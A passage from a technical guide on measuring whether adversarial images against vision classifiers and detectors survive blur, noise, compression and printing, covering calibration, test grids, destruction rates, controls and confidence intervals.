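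For images 32 pixels wide or smaller, YAMLE's code starts with much milder settings: noise of about 10 levels, Gaussian blur of 0.4 pixels, contrast of 0.75 and JPEG quality 80. A tester who copies severities from one image size to another will therefore run a different test under the same name. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Doing this with adversarial images would add compression to every other transformation, so the tester should keep the images in a lossless format.

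### What people can still recognise

An adversarial example has to leave the original content visible to people, which sets an upper limit on any transformation. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured that limit with about 2,000 participants. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose between "car" and "not car". The study covered eight transformations, with 1,000 altered images per transformation and five answers per image.

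They needed a common scale, since σ for blur and quality for JPEG don't compare. Their measure of visual change is

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, visual information fidelity, is an automatic estimate of how much of the original's visual information remains. It equals 1 for a perfect copy. If the change is invisible or improves the picture, Δv is 0. The researchers sorted the images by Δv and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. That point was 0.77 for contrast, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.94 for JPEG and 0.98 for defocus blur. People could still spot a car after losing almost all of the visual information that VIF measures.

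To use such a limit, a tester computes Δv for every image at every candidate strength and drops the combinations that exceed it. The maximum strength then differs from image to image, which is appropriate because brightening can make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but may wash out a bright one.

Hu and colleagues found that people tolerate a wider range of noise and defocus blur than ImageNet-C covers, and a narrower range of brightness. The wider limits seem to conflict with *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, which leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because it often hides the object. The difference may come from the task. Telling whether a picture shows a car is easier than picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a limit measured on the first task can be too generous for the second. The choice in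 *SwordBench* was also based on looking at the images, not on an experiment.

The limits apply only to the kind of image that people saw. For small images from another dataset, the limit for JPEG was 0.60 instead of 0.94. Within one dataset, the limits hardly changed when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of 60% of the images. A tester can therefore measure the limits once for a collection of road scenes and reuse them for similar scenes.

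This method sets a limit on the range, but it doesn't show that a real camera ever produces that much blur. A survival rate averaged over every level of distortion people can tolerate may therefore reflect conditions that the system never meets.

### The conditions a system has to work in

A system's specification narrows the range further and helps to decide which transformations belong in the test. Hu and colleagues went through CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. Forty-five of 50 transformations in common software matched an entry. The checklist doesn't give strengths for the transformations, and they point out that these depend on where the system is used. Heavy snow, for example, matters less to a car in the tropics.

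The tester can often compute the transformations' strengths from the specification. Suppose a delivery robot has to read signs 30 centimetres wide from 2 to 10 metres away, with a camera whose focal length is 800 pixels. The sign's width in the photograph is 800 × 0.3 divided by the distance in metres, or 120 pixels at 2 metres and 24 at 10. If the robot turns at 30° (0.52 radians) per second, the picture slides sideways by about 420 pixels per second. This smears the sign by 0.4 pixels in daylight, with a shutter time of 1/1000 of a second, and by 8.4 pixels at dusk, with 1/50 of a second, which is about a third of the sign's width at 10 metres.

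These ranges depend on one another. If the robot's software enlarges every sign to 224 pixels before classifying it, the same motion blur at dusk spans 16 pixels on the near sign and 78 on the far one. A grid that varied motion blur without regard to distance would include many combinations of the two that the robot can't produce.

The specification covers only the defender's side. The attacker chooses the printer, paper and location, and may choose better ones than the tester has.

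### One range measured from prints

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, based part of their range on printed patches. They had built a defence against patches that hide people from a detector. It finds the pixels that contribute most to the detector's "person" score, which tend to lie in the patch, and turns them grey. To test whether an attacker could get round this defence, they adjusted their patches to lower those contributions. An adjusted patch worked as a file but failed when printed. They attributed the failure to texture too fine for the printer or camera to reproduce, and to prints that came out darker than the files.

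The researchers added a simulation of printing. They compared the brightness of digital patches with that of the printed versions and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the differences. Its mean was 30 levels, and the simulation subtracts 30 from the red, green and blue values of every pixel. It also applies Gaussian blur with a kernel size of 2, for which the paper reports no measurement. The program applied this simulation to each adjusted patch. If the result didn't evade the defence, the program adjusted the patch further. In the paper's example, the new patch also worked as a print. Of 50 patches adjusted this way, 28 evaded the defence, though the paper gives no separate count for prints.

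The measured shift is larger than some conventional ranges. To account for changes in lighting, *DAP* and *Vision Transformers* vary brightness by ±0.1, which is about 26 levels if they use a scale from 0 to 1, as such software usually does. On Liang and colleagues' equipment, printing alone would have shifted an average patch by more than that.

Liang and colleagues report a mean difference of 30 levels but not the spread. If the standard deviation were 10, about one difference in six would exceed 40 levels, and a test at exactly 30 would miss those cases. Subtracting a constant 30 also turns every value below 30 black, whereas printed black usually photographs as dark grey.

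The blur setting is harder to reproduce because programs define it differently. Kernel size usually means the width of the window over which the software averages, but some programs ask for a radius and use it as σ, the standard deviation of a Gaussian blur. If a wave of 16 grey levels repeats every four pixels, averaging over a two-pixel window leaves 11.3 levels of it, while a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 leaves 0.1. Reporting σ in pixels avoids this confusion.

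### Calibrating a printer and camera

Calibration needs a printer, a camera, a tripod and a test chart. The chart should have a row of grey squares with known values and a straight edge between black and white, tilted by about 5°. The tester prints it on the paper meant for the adversarial images and mounts it where those images will hang. The tester then locks the camera's focus, exposure and white balance, and takes 20 photographs without moving anything. The figures in these steps are invented to show the arithmetic.

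1. Measure the tones. Average each grey square over all the photographs and compare it with its value in the file. Suppose a square of 50 comes out at 62 and one of 200 at 152. The slope is (152 − 62) / (200 − 50) = 0.6, which gives T(x) = 0.6x + 32. This print lightens the dark square by 12 levels and darkens the light one by 48. A constant shift of −18, the average of the two, would fit neither. If the other squares lie far from the line, fit a curve.
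2. Measure the blur. Undo the camera's tone curve, then work out how far each pixel near the edge lies from the edge line, and plot its value against that distance. Since the edge is tilted, the distances fall between whole pixels and the plot forms a smooth slope. Find the distance over which it climbs from 10% to 90% of the way from black to white. For a Gaussian blur this is 2.56σ, so a distance of 3.6 pixels means σ = 1.4.
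3. Separate the printer from the camera, if the two will vary independently. Photograph a razor blade against a bright background from the same place, since its edge is far sharper than a printed one. The squares of Gaussian blurs add up, so if the blade gives σ = 1.0, the printer contributes √(1.4² − 1.0²), or about 1.0.
4. Measure the noise. In each grey square, compute how much every pixel varies from one photograph to the next, and average the variances over the square. With only two photographs, subtract one from the other and divide the standard deviation of the difference by √2, so that 4.2 becomes 3.0. Subtract each photograph's average from the square first, or a flickering lamp will count as noise.
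5. Convert to the model's scale. If the system shrinks a crop from 900 pixels to 300, σ = 1.4 becomes 0.47. When the resizing averages blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, independent noise of 3.0 levels drops to 1.0.
6. Repeat the session in other light, at other distances and with fresh prints. The smallest and largest values of each quantity give the range.
7. Apply the finished transformation to the chart's file and compare the result with photographs that played no part in the fitting.

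In this example, ImageNet-C's mildest noise would be about 20 times too strong.

Image processing can distort the measurements. Sharpening makes the edge profile dip below black and overshoot white, and no Gaussian fits that shape. Noise removal changes the texture of the noise that remains, so independent synthetic noise doesn't match it even with the right σ. Video encoders often copy unchanged areas from the previous frame, which makes the noise look smaller than it is, so still photographs are safer. Comparing repeated photographs reveals only what changes between them. Paper grain and printer stripes don't change, but the tester can find them by averaging the photographs and measuring how much the pixels within one square still differ.

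The grid should extend beyond the measured range. If blur in practice runs from σ = 0.3 to 0.9, testing up to σ = 2 also shows how much more blur the attack can withstand. The test report should mark which settings correspond to measured conditions.

### Sweeps, grids, random draws and searches

Once the ranges are fixed, the tester has to decide which combinations to run. A single-factor sweep varies one transformation at a time and leaves the others off, so five transformations at ten levels each require 50 settings. A full grid tries every combination, which requires 10⁵, or 100,000, settings. With 1,000 images, the sweep takes 50,000 model runs and the grid takes 100 million. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would finish the sweep in under a minute and the grid in 28 hours. Adding a sixth transformation at ten levels would increase the grid's time to nearly 12 days. Running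 the clean control as well doubles all of these run counts and times.

Kurakin and colleagues used sweeps, which take little computation and show what each transformation does alone, but not how transformations interact. For example, the fine wave survives JPEG at quality 75 because its weight of 32 rounds up to 50. If a mild blur first reduces the weight by a quarter, to 24, it rounds to zero, so the attack would pass the blur and JPEG sweeps but fail when the two are combined.

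Random sampling covers combinations of transformations with fewer tests than a full grid. The tester draws a random value for each transformation from its range, applies all the transformations to the image, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues checked each flat adversarial image against 1,000 such draws. For an image with survival rate p, the standard error after N draws is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about one percentage point for p = 0.9 and N = 1,000. Adding transformations doesn't change that formula. A thousand draws also include a thousand different strengths of blur, whereas the full grid includes only ten.

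The result is an average over whatever distribution the tester drew from, so the write-up should state it. If σ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, three quarters of the draws lie above 0.5, so a tester interested in mild blur will learn little. Hu and colleagues drew parameters uniformly and found that ImageNet-C's five preset values either favoured some amounts of visual change or left gaps between them. This affected the comparison of models. On the small-image version of the benchmark, a model called RLAT came first of seven under JPEG compression, but it came fifth when the researchers sampled the whole range that people tolerate and measured how far accuracy fell. They also suggest checking whether there are enough draws by running the test twice with different random seeds and comparing the estimates.

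Drawing each parameter independently can combine conditions that don't occur together, such as midday sun and the sensor noise of a dark street. It's better to draw the light level first and compute the exposure, noise and shutter time from it.

A worst-case search looks for the setting that gives the worst outcome for each image, and which outcome is worst depends on the claim being tested. If a company says that blurring its camera images removes attacks, the worst setting is one at which an attack still works, whereas for a researcher's claim that a patch works in any light, it is a light in which the patch fails. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues applied this idea to rotations and shifts in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017) and found that the worst rotation and shift for each photograph fooled classifiers far more often than random ones did.

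The average survival rate of adversarial images across a grid of transformation strengths can be far lower than the worst-case rate, which is the share of images that fool the model at one or more strengths. If 100 images are tested at ten strengths of blur, and each fools the model at exactly one strength, the average rate is 10% and the worst-case rate is 100%. A grid with more strengths allows a wider gap. The average matters if the system takes a single picture in conditions set by chance, while the worst case matters if the attacker can choose the moment or if one misreading among many pictures is enough to cause harm.

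A search also finds failures that the attack didn't cause. If an unattacked image has a 2% chance of failing at each setting, independently of the other settings, 64% of unattacked images will fail at least once in 50 settings. The clean control therefore has to go through the same search with the same number of settings.

Sampling can't rule out a bad setting that it didn't try. If the attack works in only 0.1% of the range, 1,000 random draws will all miss that part 37% of the time. It makes sense to start with sweeps, which show where each transformation begins to have an effect, then draw random combinations from the measured ranges, and keep the intensive search for the most important images or claims.

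### How a grid misleads

If an attack's success rate stays the same as a transformation gets stronger, the transformation may be harmless to the attack, or the tested range may be too narrow. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which tested patches against object detectors, the digital patch worked equally well at every brightness tested. The first explanation is plausible here, since brightness changes barely affect a perturbation. To check, the tester can widen the range until the model begins to fail on unattacked images. If the attack still works at that point, the transformation doesn't remove it.

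Much stronger settings make the result worthless, because the model's answers then have little to do with the attack. ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting squeezes 255 levels into 13, which reduces a perturbation of 16 levels to less than one. The strength at which this happens varies between models, and between transformations for the same model. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *SwordBench* reports a visible loss of accuracy from the third severity of Gaussian noise, but only from the fourth severity of shot noise. One workable rule is to end each range where accuracy on unattacked images has fallen by a tenth, and to show any stronger settings separately.

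A coarse grid of blur settings hides the point at which an attack fails. Suppose an attack depends on a wave that repeats every four pixels and fails once blur has halved that wave, which happens at σ = 0.75. ImageNet-C's first setting is σ = 1, so the tester sees only that the attack survives without blur and fails at the first setting, and the remaining four settings add nothing. Equal steps in σ aren't the best choice either, because the effect of blur grows with σ². To leave 80, 60, 40 and 20% of this wave, the tester needs σ = 0.43, 0.64, 0.86 and 1.14, and three of these values are below ImageNet-C's first setting. Attacks that use other frequencies fail at other values of σ, so it helps to run a coarse sweep first and then add settings where survival drops.

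There may be no single strength of transformation above which an attack always fails. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences in which an ordinary photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. When only the photograph's scale changed, ResNet-18, a standard classifier, switched its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A classifier's answers can be just as unstable on adversarial images, and JPEG compression can strengthen a wave pattern in an image at one quality setting and remove it at another. A tester who finds that an attack fails at σ = 1 shouldn't assume that it fails at every larger σ, and should publish the results for every σ tested.

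Choosing the grid after seeing the results can skew the reported survival rate. Suppose 90% of attacks survive σ = 0.5, 45% survive σ = 1 and 5% survive σ = 2. Averaging the first two settings gives 68%, while averaging the last two gives 25%. Someone promoting an attack could accurately report the higher figure, and someone promoting a defence could accurately report the lower one. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed their settings in advance to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". They also supply four extra corruptions for tuning, so that researchers can avoid using the main ones until the final test. Testers of adversarial images can similarly choose the ranges on one set of images, write them down, and run the final test on another set. They can add settings later to locate a threshold, as long as they label them in the write-up and still calculate the headline figure from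 the original grid.

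## Measuring how many adversarial examples survive

At each setting in the grid, the model labels a batch of transformed images, and the tester turns those labels into a score. The usual score is the destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced. It is the share of successful attacks that a transformation undoes.

Let C(x) be 1 if the model gives image x its true label and 0 if it gives any other. With x for the clean image, x′ for the attacked one and T for the transformation,

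d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′))

where both sums run over all the images in the test. The product C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) is 1 only if the model reads the clean image correctly and misreads the attacked one. The bottom sum therefore counts the successful attacks, and the top sum counts those from which the model recovers after the transformation.

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 photographs. The model classifies 800 of them correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800. After a Gaussian blur, the model classifies 450 of the 600 correctly again. The destruction rate is 450/600, or 75%, and the other 25% of the attacks survived. The rate excludes the 200 photographs that the model misclassified before the attack and the 200 on which the attack failed.

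T can be any process that turns one image into another, including printing an image and photographing the print. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) applied the formula to photographs taken from different distances. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, applied it to rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression.

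The destruction rate formula leaves out failed attacks, so it doesn't measure how strong an attack is. An attack that fools the model on 10 of the 800 images has a destruction rate of zero if all 10 still fool it after the transformation. An attack that fools the model on all 800 has a rate of 50% if half stop fooling it, even though the other 400 still do. The rate is much easier to interpret alongside the number of attacks that succeeded before the transformation.

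### Errors that the transformation causes by itself

The destruction rate counts every remaining error as a surviving attack, even if the blur itself caused the error. It therefore needs a clean control, in which the tester also blurs the 600 original images. Suppose the model classifies only 480 of these (80%) correctly. Then only about 480 of the 600 attacked images could recover, so if 450 do, the blur has destroyed the attack almost completely.

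Since every attacked image has a clean twin, the tester can compare them pair by pair. The 600 pairs might divide like this:

| After the same blur | Model reads attacked image correctly | Model misreads attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads clean image correctly | 440 | 40 |
| Model misreads clean image | 10 | 110 |

Among the 480 images that remain readable without the attack, blur destroyed 440 attacks, or 92%. Only 40 attacks, or 8%, clearly survived, compared with the 25% implied by the plain destruction rate. For the ten images in the bottom left, the model read the attacked version but not the clean one. This can happen when an image lies close to the decision boundary, which is why it is better to count pairs than to divide 450 by 480.

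The corrected rate becomes less representative as the blur gets stronger, because the model can read fewer of the clean images, and those it can still read tend to be the easy ones. At a setting where it can read only 30 of the 600 originals, the corrected rate describes little beyond those 30.

### Plain patches as controls

An adversarial patch can cause an error simply because it covers part of the object. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, measured this effect with a green vase, a fixed camera and three printed patches meant to hide the vase from a detector. They varied the distance, the light bulb and the position of the patch to make 20 scenes, and recorded 500 frames of each. They also filmed every scene with a square of plain white paper in place of the patch, and the vase with no patch at each distance under each bulb.

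The detector missed the vase in all 500 frames without a patch when the vase was at its closest and lit by an LED bulb. Counting only misses would have credited even a useless patch with success in that scene. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore took the share of frames in each scene in which the detector found the vase without a patch, subtracted the share with the patch, and averaged the differences over all 20 scenes. The three adversarial patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. The white paper scored 0.241, which is higher than the weakest adversarial patch and 45% of the best one's score.

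They acknowledge that a poor baseline lowers their score just as a poor patch does. At one distance under a halogen bulb, the detector found the unobstructed vase in only 298 of 500 frames, so a patch that hid it completely could score no more than 0.6 there. The score also counts detections instead of frames. In one scene the detector found the vase twice in nearly every frame, so 500 frames gave 955 detections. If that scene had counted as 500 detections, the second patch would have scored 0.47 instead of 0.42.

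Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the baseline problem by scoring a patch only on images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. If G is the set of those images, and f is 1 when the model fails on the adversarial version and 0 otherwise, their conditional attack success rate is

cASR = (1/|G|) · Σ f, summed over the images in G

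Suppose a grey patch makes a detector miss 40 people out of 100, and an adversarial patch makes it miss the same 40 and 30 more. The adversarial patch's raw success rate is 70%, which includes the 40 people any patch would have hidden. Subtracting the two rates gives 30%, which is too low because only 60 people were left to hide. The adversarial patch hid 30 of those 60, so its conditional success rate is 50%.

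Two models can have very different sets G, which makes their conditional rates harder to compare. On 999 street photographs, one of the models that Liang, Luo and Yuan tested found the person behind the grey patch in only 305. They used only digital patches and didn't blur them. To test whether an adversarial patch survives blur, a tester has to apply the same blur to the grey patch.

### What counts as a successful attack

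The attack success rate is the share of objects that the model misreads or misses under attack, among those it reads correctly without the attack. In the example with 1,000 photographs, it is 600/800, or 75%, before any blur. To measure it under blur, the tester blurs both the original and attacked versions of all 800 images. Suppose that, of the 200 images on which the attack had failed, the model can still read 180 of the blurred originals and misreads the blurred attacked versions of five of those. Adding the 480 readable images and 40 errors from the table gives 45 errors on 660 readable images, or 7%. The same experiment has now produced survival figures of 25%, 8% and 7%, so a survival figure is of little use unless its denominator is also reported.

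Papers use different denominators for the attack success rate. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, divides the number of successful adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples, whether or not the model read the clean image correctly. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score 20% on the 1,000 photographs, since the model already misreads 200 of them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) counts only inputs that the model first read correctly, and separately reports adversarial accuracy, the share of all images that the model reads correctly under attack. Adversarial accuracy equals the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus this attack success rate. Here it is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

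When an attack is tested in photographs, the clean control photograph has to show the same object from the same view. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, count an attack on a road sign as successful only if the model classifies the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a similar check, done before its own sign attacks were tested, in which all four models correctly classified every clean photograph taken under the same conditions.

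Targeted success is a narrower measure. It counts an attack only if the model gives the label that the attacker wanted, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 73% for a "right turn" warning sign that they attacked with a faded, altered arrow. The model misread the sign in all 15 views, but in four of them it chose "yield" or "added lane" instead of the attacker's "stop". The targeted rate leaves out those four errors, which may also be dangerous for a car. Their coffee mug results show the same gap, with 71% targeted success and an error in every view.

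An attack can fail even when the overall error rate is high. An attacker who wants a car to speed up gains nothing if the model mistakes the stop sign for a "yield" sign. On datasets with many similar classes, some errors are also trivial, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

The destruction rate also doesn't show whether a targeted attack still produces the attacker's chosen label, because it counts only the images whose true label has returned. Suppose an attack makes a model classify 600 images of washing machines as toasters. After blur, the model classifies 450 as washing machines, 100 as dishwashers and 50 as toasters. The destruction rate is 75%, but only about 8% of the images still get the label the attacker wanted. For targeted attacks, all three counts are worth reporting.

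Detectors can fail in more ways because they must also place a box around the object. Liang, Luo and Yuan divide failures into omission, where the model gives no box; substitution, where it puts the box on the patch; and displacement, where the box lands on neither the person nor the patch. For one vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, the patch's conditional success rate fell from 58% on images like those used to build the patch to 35% on street photographs. The model failed less often on the street photographs, but displacements rose from 1% to 30% while omissions fell from 57% to 5%, and a car's software can detect a missing box more easily than a misplaced one.

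The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for a correct box. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. When Liang, Luo and Yuan raised that threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the conditional success rate against another model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rose from 20% to 96% with the same patch and images. Blur and noise may also shift a box slightly, so a detector test should fix the threshold in advance and apply it to the control as well.

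### Sampling error

A destruction rate d measured on a sample of images is an estimate. Its standard error, as for random draws, is √(d(1 − d)/N), where N is the number of successful attacks, not the number of photographs the tester started with. For d = 0.75 and N = 600, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points. With only 60 successful attacks, the margin is 11 points.

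This formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. If 57 of 60 attacked images recover, it gives 95% ± 5.5, a range that runs past 100%. If all 60 recover, it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, studied the problem in tests of language models, where the arithmetic is the same. They simulated tests with known true rates, and at 100 items the nominal 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Among the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval,

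(d + z²/2N ± z·√(d(1 − d)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is 86% to 98% for 57 recoveries out of 60, and 94% to 100% for 60 out of 60. For Eykholt and colleagues' coffee mug, with 10 targeted successes in 14 views, the interval is 45% to 88%.

Both formulas assume that the results are independent, but photographs of one scene are not. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero tested 80 combinations of patch and scene, and 53 of them produced detections in either none or all of the 500 frames. The 500 frames of a scene were therefore closer to one observation than to 500. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) assumed independence when they estimated that, if each frame has a 90% chance of being read correctly, an attacked sign has about a one in a million chance of fooling a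 car in half of 30 video frames. If frames succeed or fail together, as they mostly did with the vase, the chance is closer to one in ten.

The same problem occurs in software when random noise is applied repeatedly to each image. A tester who applies ten draws of noise to each of 60 attacked images has 600 results but only 60 images. If the results for one image have a correlation of 0.5, the 600 results carry about as much information as 600/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 109, independent ones. The margin of error for a survival rate of 75% is then about 8 percentage points instead of 3.5. The safe procedure is to average the draws for each image first, then compute the standard error from the 60 averages.

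Comparing two settings is more precise when both are tested on the same images. Suppose a stronger blur raises the number of recoveries from 450 to 474 out of 600, a difference of 4 percentage points. With separate sets of images, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.8 points, so chance could explain it. Now suppose the same 600 images were used, and 36 changed from misread to correct while 12 changed from correct to misread. The standard error is then √(36 + 12 − 24²/600)/600, or 1.1 points, which gives a margin of 2.2 points. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about comparing two models on the same questions, and recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples.

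### A study with both simulated changes and photographs

Kurakin and colleagues measured destruction rates for synthetic transformations and for photographs of prints. They used three attack methods against Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and assumed that the attacker knew the model completely.

The fast method takes one step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss J, which grows as the model becomes less confident in the true label, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases J:

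x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

The basic iterative method changes each pixel value by one grey level per step and then recomputes the gradient, keeping the total change within ε. It takes 20 steps for ε = 16. The least-likely-class method takes the same steps towards the category to which the model assigns the lowest probability for that image, so that the model classifies a dog as an aeroplane, for example, rather than as another breed of dog. Both iterative methods produce finer patterns and don't always change values by the full ε.

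For the simulated tests, Kurakin and colleagues used the same 1,000 images throughout, drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. They attacked each image with ε = 16, then changed its contrast or brightness or applied Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or JPEG encoding. Contrast and brightness changes destroyed less than 5% of the adversarial examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG encoding destroyed more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but none destroyed every adversarial example. Applying JPEG encoding several times had much the same effect as applying it once, and median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, had a similar effect to Gaussian blur.

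The paper reports only destruction rates for these changes, not accuracy on clean images changed in the same way. It is therefore unclear how many of the "surviving" attacks at the stronger settings were errors that the blur or noise would have caused anyway.

For the photographs, they chose 102 images for each combination of method and budget. They printed clean and adversarial versions in pairs, several pairs to a page, on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the pages with a Nexus 5x phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. They deliberately left some variation in distance, angle and lighting.

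A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to find the page, correct the perspective and cut out each image at its original size. If the program couldn't detect all four codes, it discarded the whole photograph. This typically removed 3 to 6% of the images and, according to the paper, never more than 10%. Blur or darkness that makes a QR code unreadable is also likely to destroy a fine perturbation, so these discards probably made the attacks look slightly more durable than they were.

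In the average case, Kurakin and colleagues picked the 102 images at random. The table shows the share that the model classified correctly at ε = 16.

| Method | Clean file | Clean photograph | Adversarial file | Adversarial photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

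The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on digital image files but the weakest on photographs, so digital success rate would have been a poor basis for choosing an attack for a physical test.

Kurakin and colleagues correctly conclude that an attacker using the fast method could expect the model to misread about two thirds of the photographs. But the model also misread 20% of the control photographs, which were clean images from the same pages, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of that error rate.

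In the prefiltered case, they chose 102 images for which the attack had worked well on the digital file. The model had to classify the clean version correctly, leave the true label out of its top five guesses for the adversarial version, and have at least 80% confidence in its first guess. This represents an attacker who tries many images on a computer and prints only the best. The next table gives the destruction rates for both cases. An answer is correct under the top-1 rule if the model's first guess is the true label, and under the top-5 rule if the true label is among its first five guesses.

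| Method and ε | Average, top-1 | Average, top-5 | Prefiltered, top-1 | Prefiltered, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 5.1% | 39.4% |
| Fast, 8 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 14.6% | 70.8% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 40.4% | 69.4% | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| Basic iterative, 8 | 52.1% | 90.5% | 64.7% | 91.2% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 72.2% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 97.9% |
| Least-likely class, 8 | 86.3% | 94.6% | 88.9% | 97.0% |

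The top-5 rates are higher because the true label can get back into the first five guesses more easily than into first place. A reader comparing two studies should check that both use the same rule, since switching from top-1 to top-5 raises the average-case rate for the fast method at ε = 16 from 12.5% to 40%.

A destruction rate doesn't count images that the model classifies correctly from the file but misclassifies once they are photographed, even though these new errors help the attacker. Photographing undid 12.5% of the fast method's successful attacks, yet the model's accuracy on the adversarial images hardly changed, at 36.3% for files and 36.4% for photographs. New errors must have offset the recoveries.

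Prefiltering helped the fast method and hurt the other two. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 16, the model misread 40% of the randomly chosen adversarial photographs but 12.5% of the prefiltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach very high confidence by fitting the exact pixel values, and that a photograph disturbs this fit. Another possible reason is that prefiltering selects clear pictures, which the model can more easily read correctly from a photograph. The clean photographs support this only in part, because most of the gap remains after dividing each destruction rate by the share of readable clean images that stayed readable. The results are about 81% for the randomly chosen images and 91% for the prefiltered ones.

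However, the prefiltered groups weren't equally easy to classify. At ε = 16, the model correctly classified 95.8% of the clean photographs in the least-likely-class group but only 81.8% in the fast group, even though it had correctly classified every clean file in both. The fast method probably succeeds with high confidence mainly on fragile pictures, so its group contains more of them. This slightly exaggerates the method's durability, since a picture that the model misclassifies in a clean photograph is unlikely to be classified correctly when its adversarial version is photographed. Correcting for this raises the fast method's destruction rate only from 5% to 6%, which doesn't change the ranking.

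### Whether the simulation predicted the photographs

Of the three methods, the fast method produced the attacks that survived best and the least-likely-class method produced those that survived worst, both under synthetic changes and in photographs. The samples are large enough to support this ranking. Judging from the published percentages, each average-case rate at ε = 16 is based on roughly 50 to 80 successful attacks, which gives non-overlapping Wilson intervals of about 6 to 24%, 28 to 54% and 61 to 81%.

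Kurakin and colleagues didn't measure how much their printer and phone blurred an image or changed its contrast, and didn't match any simulated setting to those changes, so the simulation doesn't predict a destruction rate that the photographs could contradict. The rate is zero with no blur and reached 80 to 90% with strong blur for the iterative methods, so some strength in between will give 72.2% for the least-likely-class method. Finding that strength afterwards wouldn't show that the simulation matches real conditions. A more informative test, which the paper doesn't try, would be to look for a single setting that gives roughly 12.5%, 40.4% and 72.2% for the three methods at once, because one setting is unlikely to fit all three results by chance.

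The two parts of the study also used different images, and only the photographs combined several changes. The agreement on ranking is therefore good evidence that simple transformations can show which attacks are more fragile, but it is not evidence that a 40% destruction rate in software would also be 40% when the images are printed and photographed.

That same year, Graese and colleagues came closer to matching their settings to real conditions, using handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. They printed and scanned an image and estimated the resulting changes, including about one pixel of blur horizontally and half a pixel vertically. They then applied these changes in software to 10,000 clean digits and 10,000 digits attacked with the fast method. Blur alone restored the correct reading for 59% of the attacked digits, and a combination of shifting, noise, blur, cropping and resizing restored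 it for 80%. The combination lowered accuracy on the clean digits only from 99.0% to 97.7%, so the attack caused almost all of the remaining errors on the attacked digits.

They concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". This is too strong, because for each digit they used the smallest ε that fooled the model, and attacks that barely succeed are the easiest to undo. Kurakin and colleagues used the largest perturbation allowed on every image, and most of the fast method's attacks survived.

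Graese and colleagues' results also show that a score can include recoveries that the transformation didn't cause. They retrained their model on transformed digits and tested it on the same attacked images, which were designed to fool the original model. The retrained model classified 57% of them correctly without any transformation and 60% after blur, so blur added only 3 points. A destruction rate for the retrained model would have to be calculated only from the images that still fooled it before they were transformed.

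Graese and colleagues based their simulation settings on a real print but didn't print the attacked digits, so they had no photographs or scans to compare with their 80% figure. Kurakin and colleagues took photographs but didn't match their simulation settings to them. An experiment that did both would also need more prints. With about 55 successful attacks, the margin of error is 13 percentage points at a rate of 50%, so a simulation that was wrong by 10 points could easily appear accurate. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 384 successful attacks. For the basic iterative method, that requires printing about 700 pairs, or fewer if the tester simulates the same images and compares each one with its own photograph.

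## Testing attacks that were optimised for the same transformations

Kurakin and colleagues treated their success rate in photographs as a lower bound, since they hadn't optimised their images to survive being photographed. An attacker who does can achieve a much higher success rate.

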